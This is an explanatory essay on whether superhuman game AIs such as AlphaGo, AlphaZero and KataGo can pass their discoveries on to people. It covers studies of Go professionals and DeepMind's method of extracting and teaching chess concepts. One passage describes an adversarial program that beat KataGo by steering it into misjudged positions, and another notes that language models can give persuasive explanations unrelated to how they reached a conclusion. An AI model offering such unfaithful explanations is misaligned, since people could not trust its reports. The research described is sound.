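# Can advanced AI explain its discoveries to humans?

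## What would it mean for a machine to explain a discovery?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now find things that no person had found before. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised professional players with its moves. A year later, its successor AlphaZero worked out its own way of playing chess, and by 2026 AI systems were proving mathematical statements that nobody had proved before. People can use such discoveries without an explanation. For example, a player can copy a move, and a mathematician can cite a theorem. Whether people can also learn from these discoveries is a separate and fairly new question.

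The question is new because human discoverers mostly had to understand their subject to discover anything. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that philosophers of science could therefore treat discovery and understanding as a single practice. Machines may make discoveries without that understanding. *EurekaBench* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI agents can reach new scientific insights, starts from the observation that a correct solution need not deepen anyone's understanding. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes that science keep track of verified findings and understood findings separately. That division is still a little coarse, because at least four different things can pass from a discoverer to a learner. A small chess problem can show all four.

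### Four things that can pass to a learner

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. Suppose Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, with a black rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on c4, and the queen has a clear diagonal to g8, the square between the king and the rook. The other pieces are too far away to matter. White moves the queen to g8, where Black can take it.

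Sacrificing the queen on g8 forces checkmate, though it looks like a blunder because the queen is the strongest piece. The king cannot take the queen because the knight guards g8, so the rook has to. The knight then jumps to f7 and gives check. This is checkmate because Black's own rook and pawns fill every square around the king and no black piece can capture the knight.

The least White could tell a beginner here is the **result**, queen to g8. Knowing this wins the beginner the game but doesn't help them in the next one.

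White could also give **grounds for believing** that the move wins. These might be only testimony ("a program that never loses recommends it") or a check that the beginner carries out alone. Black has only one legal reply here, and a knight move then ends the game, so anyone who knows the rules can confirm the win in a minute. Verification means establishing that a result is correct, whether or not anyone knows why.

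**Skill** is different again. A pupil who has drilled fifty positions of this type will spot the queen move at a glance, even in the opposite corner with the king on a8, but may be unable to explain why it works. Experts often have the same difficulty. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) recalls that people building expert systems in the 1980s, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, found that the specialists often could not put into words the knowledge behind their judgements.

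**Understanding** means being able to say why a result holds, apply it to new cases and build on it. The queen sacrifice works because it forces the rook from f8 to g8. There the rook blocks the only square the king could have escaped to once the knight left h6, and it no longer guards f7. (If White plays the knight to f7 straight away, the rook takes it.) Someone who sees this can also tell when the sacrifice fails. It fails if there is no pawn on h7, because the king can escape to that square, or if Black has a bishop on e8, because the bishop can capture the knight.

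A discovery can be hard to find, hard to check or hard to learn, and one difficulty doesn't imply the others. The mate in the same example is hard for a beginner to find, trivial to check and not very hard to learn. If a Go move pays off only a hundred moves later, nobody can check it by going through the replies, even though the idea behind it may turn out to be simple. And a computer might confirm every step of a proof that no mathematician can follow as a whole.

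### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that specialists had expected such a result to be at least ten years away. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A game lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 80 turns and 35 moves in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). No computer can search all the continuations, so a program has to consider fewer moves at each turn and stop searching before the game ends.

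AlphaGo used two neural networks, a policy network and a value network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The policy network takes in a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move, so the program can concentrate on a few promising ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program need not play every line out to the end.

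DeepMind trained the networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, and it got 57% right on positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then trained by self-play, which means it played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the copy's weights to make the choices that had led to wins more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Finally, the value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

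During an actual game, AlphaGo combines the networks with tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the program keeps three numbers: the policy network's probability *P*, the number of visits so far *N*, and the average estimate *Q* of how well things turned out after that move. Each run of the search starts from the current board and keeps following the move with the largest value of

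*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

The term *u* is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so that the search also tries other moves. When a run reaches a position it has not examined before, AlphaGo evaluates the position with both the value network and a very fast playout to the end of the game. It combines the two results and uses them to update *Q* for every move along the path. AlphaGo repeats this until time is up, then plays the move with the most visits.

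*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a simpler design in which a single network gives both the move probabilities **p** and the expected outcome *v*. The network is trained without human games. It starts from random play, given only the rules, and improves by repeating three steps. First, the search looks ahead to find better move probabilities, **π**, than the network's first guess. The program plays a whole game this way, which ends with a result *z* of +1, 0 or −1. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following quantity.

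(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + a penalty on large weights

The squared term shrinks when the network predicts the game's outcome more accurately, and the middle term shrinks when the network's first guess is closer to the search's final result. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a champion program, and lost none. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

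### Why no reasons come with the move

That training formula doesn't measure whether anyone can follow the play, so it should not be surprising that these programs produce moves and numbers. Silver, Huang and colleagues show what AlphaGo output for one position in an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. It gave estimated winning percentages for the leading moves, the policy network's probabilities, the share of search runs that went to each move, and the line of play that the search had visited most. Fan Hui did not play the reply in that line, but in his commentary after the game he preferred it. He had learned something from the line, but AlphaGo gave no reasons for the reply, so any reasons he had for preferring it were his own.

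Older chess programs were slightly easier to explain. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had written by hand, such as material, mobility and king safety. A programmer could see how much of a score came from king safety. AlphaZero's estimate comes from a network whose numbers have no such labels.

A line of play is sometimes itself a reason for the move. In the queen sacrifice, the line ends in checkmate and Black has no alternatives along the way, so the search tree contains a complete demonstration. Most lines end instead in a position that the network rates as favourable, which leaves unexplained why that position is good. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to c1. Part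 of its calculation runs for eight moves, with side branches, and ends with the verdict that White is better. The researchers had to add the kind of explanation a student wants, which is that the idea is to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board.

### Human knowledge and machine knowledge

In a talk reported in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Been Kim, who studies how to interpret AI systems, described two partly overlapping circles. One contains everything that people can represent, and the other contains everything that a machine can represent. Kim put move 37, an AlphaGo move against Lee Sedol that commentators found very strange, in the part that belongs only to the machine. She hopes for some kind of shared language that would enlarge the overlap.

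Schut, Kim and colleagues use *H* for roughly what humans know and *M* for roughly what a machine knows. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, is what both know, and *H* − *M* is what only people know. **Machine-only knowledge**, *M* − *H*, is what an AI system can use but no human yet knows. Once people learn something from this region, it moves into the overlap. Schut and colleagues argue that most research on interpreting AI systems has tried to fit *M* into the overlap by looking inside the machine for ideas that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) go further in *Position*, arguing that people will need new words for some machine concepts.

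The picture is only illustrative. Nobody can count what is in either circle, and Schut and colleagues use "knowledge" and "representational space" interchangeably for convenience. They list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They exclude the first from *M* − *H*, which seems right. A program that finds a forced mate thirty moves deep by examining millions of positions a second has outdone every human, but the line may be merely long, with no idea in it for anyone to learn.

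A teacher would look in the machine-only region for a concept, which is a unit of knowledge that helps its holder solve problems and can be passed to another learner. Schut and colleagues give the example of a bird's beak. Someone who knows what a beak is can use it to pick out birds. "Unit" means that the concept includes nothing irrelevant. They also tie the definition to a demonstration that passing the concept to another agent helps that agent with a task.

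### Michie's yardstick

The British computer scientist Donald Michie had made a similar demand decades earlier. He judged machine learning separately on how accurate its predictions were and how comprehensible its hypotheses were to people. According to *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), later definitions of the field kept only accuracy because, unlike comprehensibility, it was easy to measure.

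In 1988 Michie sorted learning systems into three grades, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out in full:

- A **weak** learner makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- A **strong** learner does this and also states what it has learned in symbols, for example as a rule.
- An **ultra-strong** learner does both, and states its rule in such a way that people who receive it perform better than people who study the data alone.

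*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes that "weak" does not describe a learner's performance. AlphaZero is a weak learner in Michie's sense, but it plays better chess than any human.

The step from strong to ultra-strong is larger than it may look. A program that printed its rule as a million lines of logic would count as strong, though nobody would learn anything from it. An unsuitable rule can even do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports that some machine-learned rules left people playing a game worse than people who had taught themselves.

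Comparing people who receive an explanation with people who study only the data is also important. Go players who spend a year with AlphaGo's games will probably improve, as they would with any strong player's games. To credit an explanation with the improvement, one has to show that it helped players improve more than they would have from the games alone.

Still, Michie's top grade mostly measures skill. A person might follow a machine's rule, get better results and have no idea why the rule holds. On the fourfold division above, that person has much more than a bare result, but not yet understanding.

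### Why a transfer test beats a feeling

Researchers can use a transfer test to find out whether people perform better. It sets unseen problems to show whether a learner gained a usable idea or only copied answers. Muggleton and colleagues built one into their definition of comprehensibility, which *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces. In their definition, a group of people study a rule briefly and then, without seeing it again, classify new material that the experimenter draws at random from the cases the rule covers. The rule's comprehensibility for that group is their average accuracy.

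Taking the rule away stops people from just looking up the answer. Using new material stops them from relying on memory, and drawing it at random stops the teacher from picking favourable cases. The score applies to a particular group, so a rule can be comprehensible to grandmasters and useless to beginners, which is surely how it should be.

Researchers could instead ask people whether they understood, which is easier but much less reliable. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) warns that people's own reports may be biased by how well they know the domain, so it measures how well they predict. King also worries that a language model can produce a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

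A teacher might tell the beginner in the earlier example that moving the queen to g8 works because it seizes control of Black's back row. This sounds plausible, and the beginner may feel that they understand the move. The explanation is wrong, but the move wins, so nothing in this game exposes the error. If the beginner believes the teacher and plays the same move in the same position without the knight on h6, the king will take the queen.

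A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. If the new problems are too much like the old ones, people can pass by matching patterns. Some improvement may also come from practice, so a test needs a comparison group that had the same practice but no explanation. The pupil who drilled fifty positions would also pass most such tests without being able to say why the sacrifice works. To test understanding, an examiner has to include cases where the sacrifice fails, such as the one with the bishop on e8, and ask what has changed.

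## Did Go players come to understand the machines' moves?

Professional Go players have studied superhuman programs for almost ten years, and databases contain every move from most of the players' official games. This makes Go an unusually well-documented case of people learning from machines whose moves come without explanations.

Go players learned from several programs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 was first trained on human games. It was followed by AlphaGo Master, which beat top players in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play (Park, 2022, *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*). DeepMind published papers and game records but never released the software. From 2017, players could instead run open programs built on the same methods, such as Leela Zero and later KataGo.

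### Move 37

AlphaGo played black in its second game against Lee. On move 37, it put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge of the board, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and builds strength in the centre.

Players knew the shoulder hit well but normally used it against stones on the third line. Using it against a stone on the fourth line lets the opponent surround a wide strip of territory along the edge, and generations of teachers had taught that this gives away too much. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo's policy network treated it as a move that people almost never make. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search rated the resulting positions higher than those that followed from other moves.

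Some commentators first took the move for a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before answering it. Fan Hui, who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, called the move beautiful and said he had never seen a human play one like it. Part of the shock came from the game's reputation. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, Go had felt uniquely human because of its depth and its resistance to brute-force calculation.

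AlphaGo won the game, but that is weak evidence that the move was good, since such a strong program might well have won with an ordinary one. Players later justified the move in familiar terms, usually by saying that the stone gave Black influence over the centre, where it worked with Black's other stones, and that this was worth more than White's territory at the side. Players can repeat that explanation and try it in other games, and professionals have since played fifth-line shoulder hits. But people supplied the explanation, and nothing in AlphaGo's output could confirm that it was the right one.

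### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

A single move in the middle of a single game gives players little to reuse. An opening sequence is more useful because it can come up in any corner of any game.

The 3-3 point is on the third line from both edges of a corner. Players often begin one step further out, on the 4-4 point, where a stone faces the centre but leaves the corner open. The opponent can then invade at the 3-3 point and take the corner. Players were traditionally taught to wait before invading, because an early invader gains a small territory while the other side gets a wall of stones facing the centre that may help it for the rest of the game.

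AlphaGo Master invaded the corner much earlier, when the sides of the board were still almost empty. The self-play games that DeepMind published in 2017 also included this early invasion, and professionals soon made it a standard opening. They found a reason for it by comparing the new sequence with the old one. Traditionally, the invader played two moves along the second line to secure the corner, and the replies made the opponent's wall solid. AlphaGo left out this exchange, so the wall keeps weak points that the invader can attack later, and the invader gets to play first somewhere else.

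This reason is more useful than the one for move 37 because a player can also use it to decide when not to invade. If the opponent already has stones along the side that would work well with the wall, the invasion is less attractive. A player who can make that judgement in a new game has at least part of what understanding requires. However, this explanation is also a human reconstruction.

Professionals also borrowed other ideas for playing in the corner. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo's next move*, the Chinese player Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, opened a 2017 game against AlphaGo with a stone on the 3-3 point, which human players rarely did but AlphaGo often did. Ke played in an empty corner, which is different from invading one the opponent has already claimed. He lost the game by half a point.

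Professionals' corner openings changed substantially in the following years. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play began. The first strong open program, an update of Leela, came out in February 2017. The pattern that became the most common after that had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose to as much as 37%, after staying between 8% and 13% for about fifteen years.

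The researchers also used an index of concentration, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, which gives the chance that two games picked at random have the same corner pattern. That chance rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20. Professionals were playing moves that looked new compared with earlier decades, but they were increasingly playing the same new moves as each other.

### Did players' decisions improve?

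Professionals can adopt an opening just because others play it, so two research teams measured how good the professionals' moves were. Both used the Go program Leela Zero to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move the player chose and after the move the program rated highest. If the estimates are 52% and 55%, the player's move lost three percentage points. Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a match, so any reduction in this loss has to come from what they learned beforehand.

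Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, applied the measure to 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The average move lost 3.52 points. The researchers split the games at two dates to find out what players needed to see to learn. After March 2016, players could study the moves AlphaGo had made. After October 2017, they could also use Leela Zero to see which other moves it had considered, the estimated chance of winning with each, and how it expected play to continue. The points lost per move hardly changed after the first date but fell clearly after the second.

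Players doing military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the military had little access to computers powerful enough to run the programs. Their moves showed no clear improvement. This comparison is weaker than it may look, because these players also had little time for any kind of study and could enter at most about one tournament a month. The lack of study time alone might have kept them from improving, and with so few games a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

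Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the "reasoning processes" of AI, but that term overstates what the programs showed, which was a list of percentages and lines of play. Open programs also let players set up any position, try a move that had seemed natural and see how the program would counter it. AlphaGo's published games did not show what would have followed from moves that AlphaGo had not played. Because the analysis and the ability to request it at will arrived together, the study cannot separate their benefits, and the second may well have mattered more.

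Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019 in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Before Leela's update of February 2017, a professional's move reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards, this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Moves that reduced the chance of winning by ten points or more also became about a third less frequent. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, had brought no such improvement. This suggests that players benefited from the strength of the new programs and not just from having a computer to practise with.

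The two studies differ by about eight months on when useful access began, but their results are reasonably consistent. Choi and colleagues estimate that the improvement was only 0.22 points in the first quarter after Leela's update and then grew by about 0.12 points every quarter, so most of the gain came after Leela Zero had appeared.

Scoring players with the kind of program they had been copying is somewhat circular. Game results are a more independent check. Players under 27 improved more than older players, and their winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since young players tend to get stronger while older ones decline.

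### Understanding or memorised openings?

Players could have improved by understanding the new moves or by memorizing them. The part of the game in which they improved helps show which, because openings repeat from game to game while later positions are nearly always new. Better play in the middle of professional games would suggest that players could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar positions.

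The professionals did rather poorly on this test. Shin and colleagues found nearly all of the improvement in each player's first 50 moves and none that they could readily see between the 51st and the 140th. Figures from Choi and colleagues show a similar pattern. Younger players improved more than older ones by 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of the game, but by only 0.050 points per move over the first 180. If the younger players had gained no extra advantage after move 30, the average over 180 moves would still be about 0.034, so the first 30 moves account for about two-thirds of their extra gain.

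Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation: players are most uncertain at the start of a game, so they have the most to learn there. The Korean data do not fit this very well. Professionals lost the most per move between their 31st and 60th moves, so they had more room to improve in the early middle game than in the opening. Yet their improvement faded at around the 50th move. Shin and colleagues suspect that middle-game positions are too complex and too varied for players to find lessons that carry over.

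The moves that players adopted also look somewhat like copying. A player who has memorised a sequence plays the program's first choice, but one who has absorbed a general principle might as easily pick its third. After the open programs arrived, younger players became more likely, relative to older ones, to play the program's first choice, by 3.1 percentage points. The relative increase for playing any of its top five choices was smaller, at 1.8 points.

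Still, memory is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because opponents leave the memorised sequences long before each player has made fifty moves, or a hundred in total. Professionals must either have handled some unfamiliar positions better or have reached easier positions after the opening. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

In their study of corner patterns, Choi and colleagues argue that understanding did play a part. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of ranked professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. The researchers attribute this gap to the best players' ability to work out for themselves why the program's moves are good and how to follow them up. This is plausible, but it assumes that players who adopted the moves understood them. Top players also have stronger reasons to prepare, because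 their opponents will punish an outdated opening. And in the earlier study, the weakest professionals reduced the harm their moves did to their position slightly more than the strongest did (by up to 49.3%, compared with 44.8%), so faster adoption was not matched by greater improvement.

Once the programs were available, players also spent less time on their corner patterns and more on the later stages, which they could not prepare. Players who had learned the openings at home would be expected to do this whether or not they knew the reasons for the moves. Neither team asked players to explain a move, or changed a position to see whether they noticed that the usual reply no longer worked. These studies therefore show a clear gain in skill, mostly in the opening, but they largely did not measure understanding.

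### Learning from a program that gives no reasons

In *The Game Is Not over Yet* (2020), Attila Egri-Nagy, a mathematician who uses Go in his teaching, and Antti Törmänen, who works at the Japan Go Association, argue that how much a person can learn from a program's line of play depends on that person. A line is most helpful when the player could have thought of the idea but missed a key move several steps later, because seeing that move lets the player understand the rest.

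More often, in their view, a program chooses a different move because it evaluates the whole board better. The player's own move may be good and lose only a little compared with the program's. A strong player can review an entire game and find dozens of these small losses without discovering any idea that would prevent the next one. This may be why professionals improved so little in the middle game, where most positions are of this kind.

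Memorising long sequences partly gets around the difficulty. A player who knows a fair sequence for each corner will make fewer small errors. But Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that if an opponent departs from the sequence, the player may have no idea what to do. In the 3-3 invasion, for example, a player who has only memorised the moves would not know how to attack a wall that the opponent had built slightly differently.

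A later paper, *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2022), compares a Go program to a teacher who does not speak and can only point. According to the paper, learning from a teacher normally requires that the teacher knows more than the student, that the teacher can explain it, and that the student can follow the explanation. A Go program meets only the first condition, so the student has to do the work that a human teacher would do.

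They propose that players behave like scientists. After a loss, a player should write down a hypothesis about what went wrong, such as a mistaken plan or a misjudged position, before turning on the program to test it. They regard a plan as a kind of explanation because it gives each move a purpose. Committing to a plan before checking it lets a player find out whether the thinking behind it was sound, whereas looking up the program's best move straight away gives only the answer to that position.

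The method can confirm that a move is good even when the player's reason for it is wrong. One remedy is to change the position. If a player thinks that an early 3-3 invasion works because of a weak point in the opponent's wall, the player can add a stone that repairs the weak point and run the program again. If the program still rates the invasion just as highly, the explanation needs revising. Go programs are well suited to this because they can evaluate as many altered positions as the player wants, each within seconds. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe the programs as an inexhaustible source of experiments, but they report no trial comparing players who use the method with players who simply look up moves.

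People can also use a program to measure ideas they already have. Go players often call a move "urgent", and teachers have long relied on examples to show what this means. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2023), in *The cost of passing*, measure urgency as the expected score a player would lose by passing instead of making the move. Students can use this measure to check their sense of urgency against thousands of positions, though it doesn't reveal a new concept.

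Park considers whether the programs became harder to explain as they improved. Observers could compare the first AlphaGo's two networks to a person who has a hunch and then evaluates it, but later versions merged the networks into one. Park describes the suspicion that DeepMind did this deliberately to make its programs less explainable, but he then interprets the change more favourably. The merger probably matters less than the suspicion implies, since the single network still both suggests moves and evaluates positions.

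### When the program is wrong

All of these methods treat the program's evaluation as correct, and it is usually the best one available. But AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match with Lee after his 78th move, which Google DeepMind describes as just as unlikely as move 37. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen cite that game as one in which the program misjudged a position. In 2020, they thought such errors were specific to particular networks and could not be produced reliably.

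By early 2023, researchers had trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudged. The adversary won more than nine in ten games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though it was weak enough in general that amateurs could beat it.

The adversary's most effective method begins by letting KataGo form a closed ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo continues to rate its position as winning until it can no longer save the ring, and it loses all of the ring's stones at once. A reasonably experienced human player would see the danger much earlier.

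Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who was part of the research team, learned the method by studying records of the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a program running KataGo, without computer help. The adversary's games came with no explanation, but Pelrine could describe the weakness and exploit it in new games. His wins are better evidence of a usable idea than wins from a memorised opening would be, because he had to adapt the plan to each game as it developed.

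This trick was hard to discover but easy to check and learn. Anyone can see whether the ring comes off the board. The value of move 37, however, depends on many small advantages that add up over the rest of the game. That difference helps explain why one player could master the trick from game records, while professionals are still unsure of the reasons for many of the moves that programs recommend.

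The weakness hardly affects the studies of move quality, because rings of this kind are rare in professional games. It matters more to a player who takes each percentage as fact. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that a perfect player would give every position a winning chance of 0%, 50% or 100%, since the outcome with best play is always a loss, a draw or a win. A rating of 63% is therefore an estimate, made without working out the result of best play. When the program's top two moves are only a percentage point apart, a player who finds the second easier to understand has good reason to play it.

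### How professionals study with AI

Players used to go through a finished game together and argue about where it had been lost. Choi and colleagues quote interviews with Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean player ranked first in the world in 2020, who by 2021 considered such discussions "almost meaningless" because the program shows at once where the winning chance fell. He counted a drop from 60% to 40% as an error and a drop from 80% to 20% as a critical mistake. The program finds the mistake faster and more accurately than a group of players could. But players also gave reasons in words during those discussions, and a graph of winning chances doesn't provide them.

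Lee Sedol took a hopeful view in *8 years later* (2024), writing that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves, strategies and ideas. Lantz reports in *go lives* that many professionals also play practice games against KataGo or other programs and sometimes publish those games. Lantz adds that Shin has played KataGo in a formal match.

Ten years after the match with Lee, the more common complaint is that everyone now plays alike. In *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, Griffin (2026) describes professionals who train to reproduce a program's moves even though the reasoning behind them remains mysterious. Griffin also writes that creativity has gone from the game. The corner statistics support the complaint about sameness, at least for the first few moves, but they don't show that creativity has disappeared. Players now spend more time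 on the later part of the game, where they cannot prepare and have to think for themselves.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen warned in 2020 that many Go teachers could lose their jobs now that a phone can identify a student's mistakes. But they added that teachers, unlike the programs, can explain why a move is good or bad.

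## Can AlphaZero's chess concepts be taught to grandmasters?

Go players had to work out the reasons for a program's moves on their own. In chess, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to take ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to four top grandmasters. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that all four solved more puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones. Unlike the 2023 preprint, the published version gives the number of puzzles behind each percentage, which makes the result easier to judge.

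### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

Teaching is easier when teacher and pupil already share some ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game.

Each layer of a neural network computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's. McGrath and colleagues used probes to find out what information the activations contain. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. If it predicts well on positions it was not fitted to, the layer holds that information in an easily readable form. The team built probes for the parts of Stockfish's hand-written scoring formula and for 116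 other concepts they programmed themselves.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until AlphaZero had completed about 32,000 of its million training steps, and then improved quickly. The information usually became readable in the first half of the network. In the 12 positions where a probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula still counted that queen, while AlphaZero's network seems to have already factored in its loss.

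The match with human concepts was imperfect, and some of it weakened as AlphaZero improved. For example, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network during training, then harder. The strongest version of AlphaZero may have replaced that measure with something better, but a probe cannot show what, because it can only detect concepts that somebody has already defined. A probe also cannot show whether AlphaZero uses the information it finds in the network to choose moves.

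### Finding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's choices to find concepts that nobody has defined. Its tree search selects one line of play and rejects others. Each position along these lines produces its own activations, and the researchers look for a pattern that is stronger along the chosen line than along a rejected one.

They describe the pattern with a concept vector, which is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score. The method solves this problem:

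minimise ‖**v**‖₁, subject to **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t* of the line

Here **v** is the concept vector, and **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations *t* moves into the chosen and rejected lines. The dot means "multiply and add up", and ‖**v**‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping that total small pushes most of the weights to zero. The method looks for the sparsest vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected line at every step.

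Suppose a layer had only three numbers. One move into the chosen line they are (2, 1, 5), and one move into the rejected line they are (1, 1, 5). A move later they are (3, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) give the chosen line scores of 2 and 3, and the rejected line 1 and 1. The first number is enough to separate the lines, so the other two get no weight. (A working version also has to require a minimum gap between the scores, because a vector made only of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.)

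Some plans work by preventing something, so the researchers also solve the problem with the inequality reversed. They leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also compare the chosen line with alternatives that branch off a few moves later, which adds conditions and makes a meaningless vector less likely to fit.

Even so, the layers Schut and colleagues studied contain 16,384 numbers, and with that many adjustable weights, some vector will nearly always separate a handful of lines of play. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of a concept. The researchers acknowledge that many of their vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only a single position.

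The researchers narrowed the search in two ways before filtering the results. First, they used only positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The differences between their choices reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training.

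Second, they looked for the layers where AlphaZero's games differ most from human ones, by counting the independent directions in which the activations vary. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The counts for the board positions were almost the same (728 and 730), so the gap arises inside the network. The extra directions might contain unfamiliar concepts, but they might also reflect differences that have little to do with good play.

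### Can a weaker network learn the concept?

The first filter tests teachability, which is how much a learner who lacks a concept improves on unseen problems after being taught it. The researchers collect other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. They use some prototypes for teaching and keep the rest for the test.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. For each concept, the researchers pick the latest version that agrees with the final AlphaZero, the teacher, on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This student plays reasonable chess but mostly misses the concept. The researchers then train it on the teaching positions to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's, and count how often the two choose the same move in the test positions.

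Any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so as a comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept's positions as it would have after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

The students who learned from prototypes also did better on random positions than those who had trained on random positions. This suggests that prototypes are good training material in general, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the particular concept.

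This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the removal to their rule for choosing the student, which was to select the latest version of AlphaZero with less than 20% agreement. The article's main text gives no separate figure for concepts that a student studied and failed to learn. Some further condition was probably involved in the removal, because a very early version of AlphaZero should disagree with the final one almost everywhere, so the rule alone seems too easy to satisfy to remove so many. The percentage describes the output of a search that produces many useless vectors, and it is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

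Passing the filter doesn't show that a person could learn the concept either. The student is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same design, so the two networks may already represent chess positions in similar ways. A person also can't learn as the student does, by having millions of weights adjusted.

### Is the concept new?

The second filter removes vectors that human games could explain. The researchers take the activations that grandmasters' games produce in AlphaZero's network and reduce them to a set of basic directions, **u**₁ʰ, **u**₂ʰ and so on. They do the same for AlphaZero's games to get **u**₁ᵃ, **u**₂ᵃ and so on. Then they try to rebuild the concept vector by scaling and adding directions from each set:

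novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The scaling factors β and γ bring each reconstruction as close to **v** as possible. Each term is the squared error that remains, so the score is positive when the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games is closer to **v** than the one from human games. The researchers repeat the calculation with different numbers of basic directions and keep a vector only if the score is positive every time.

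The second filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

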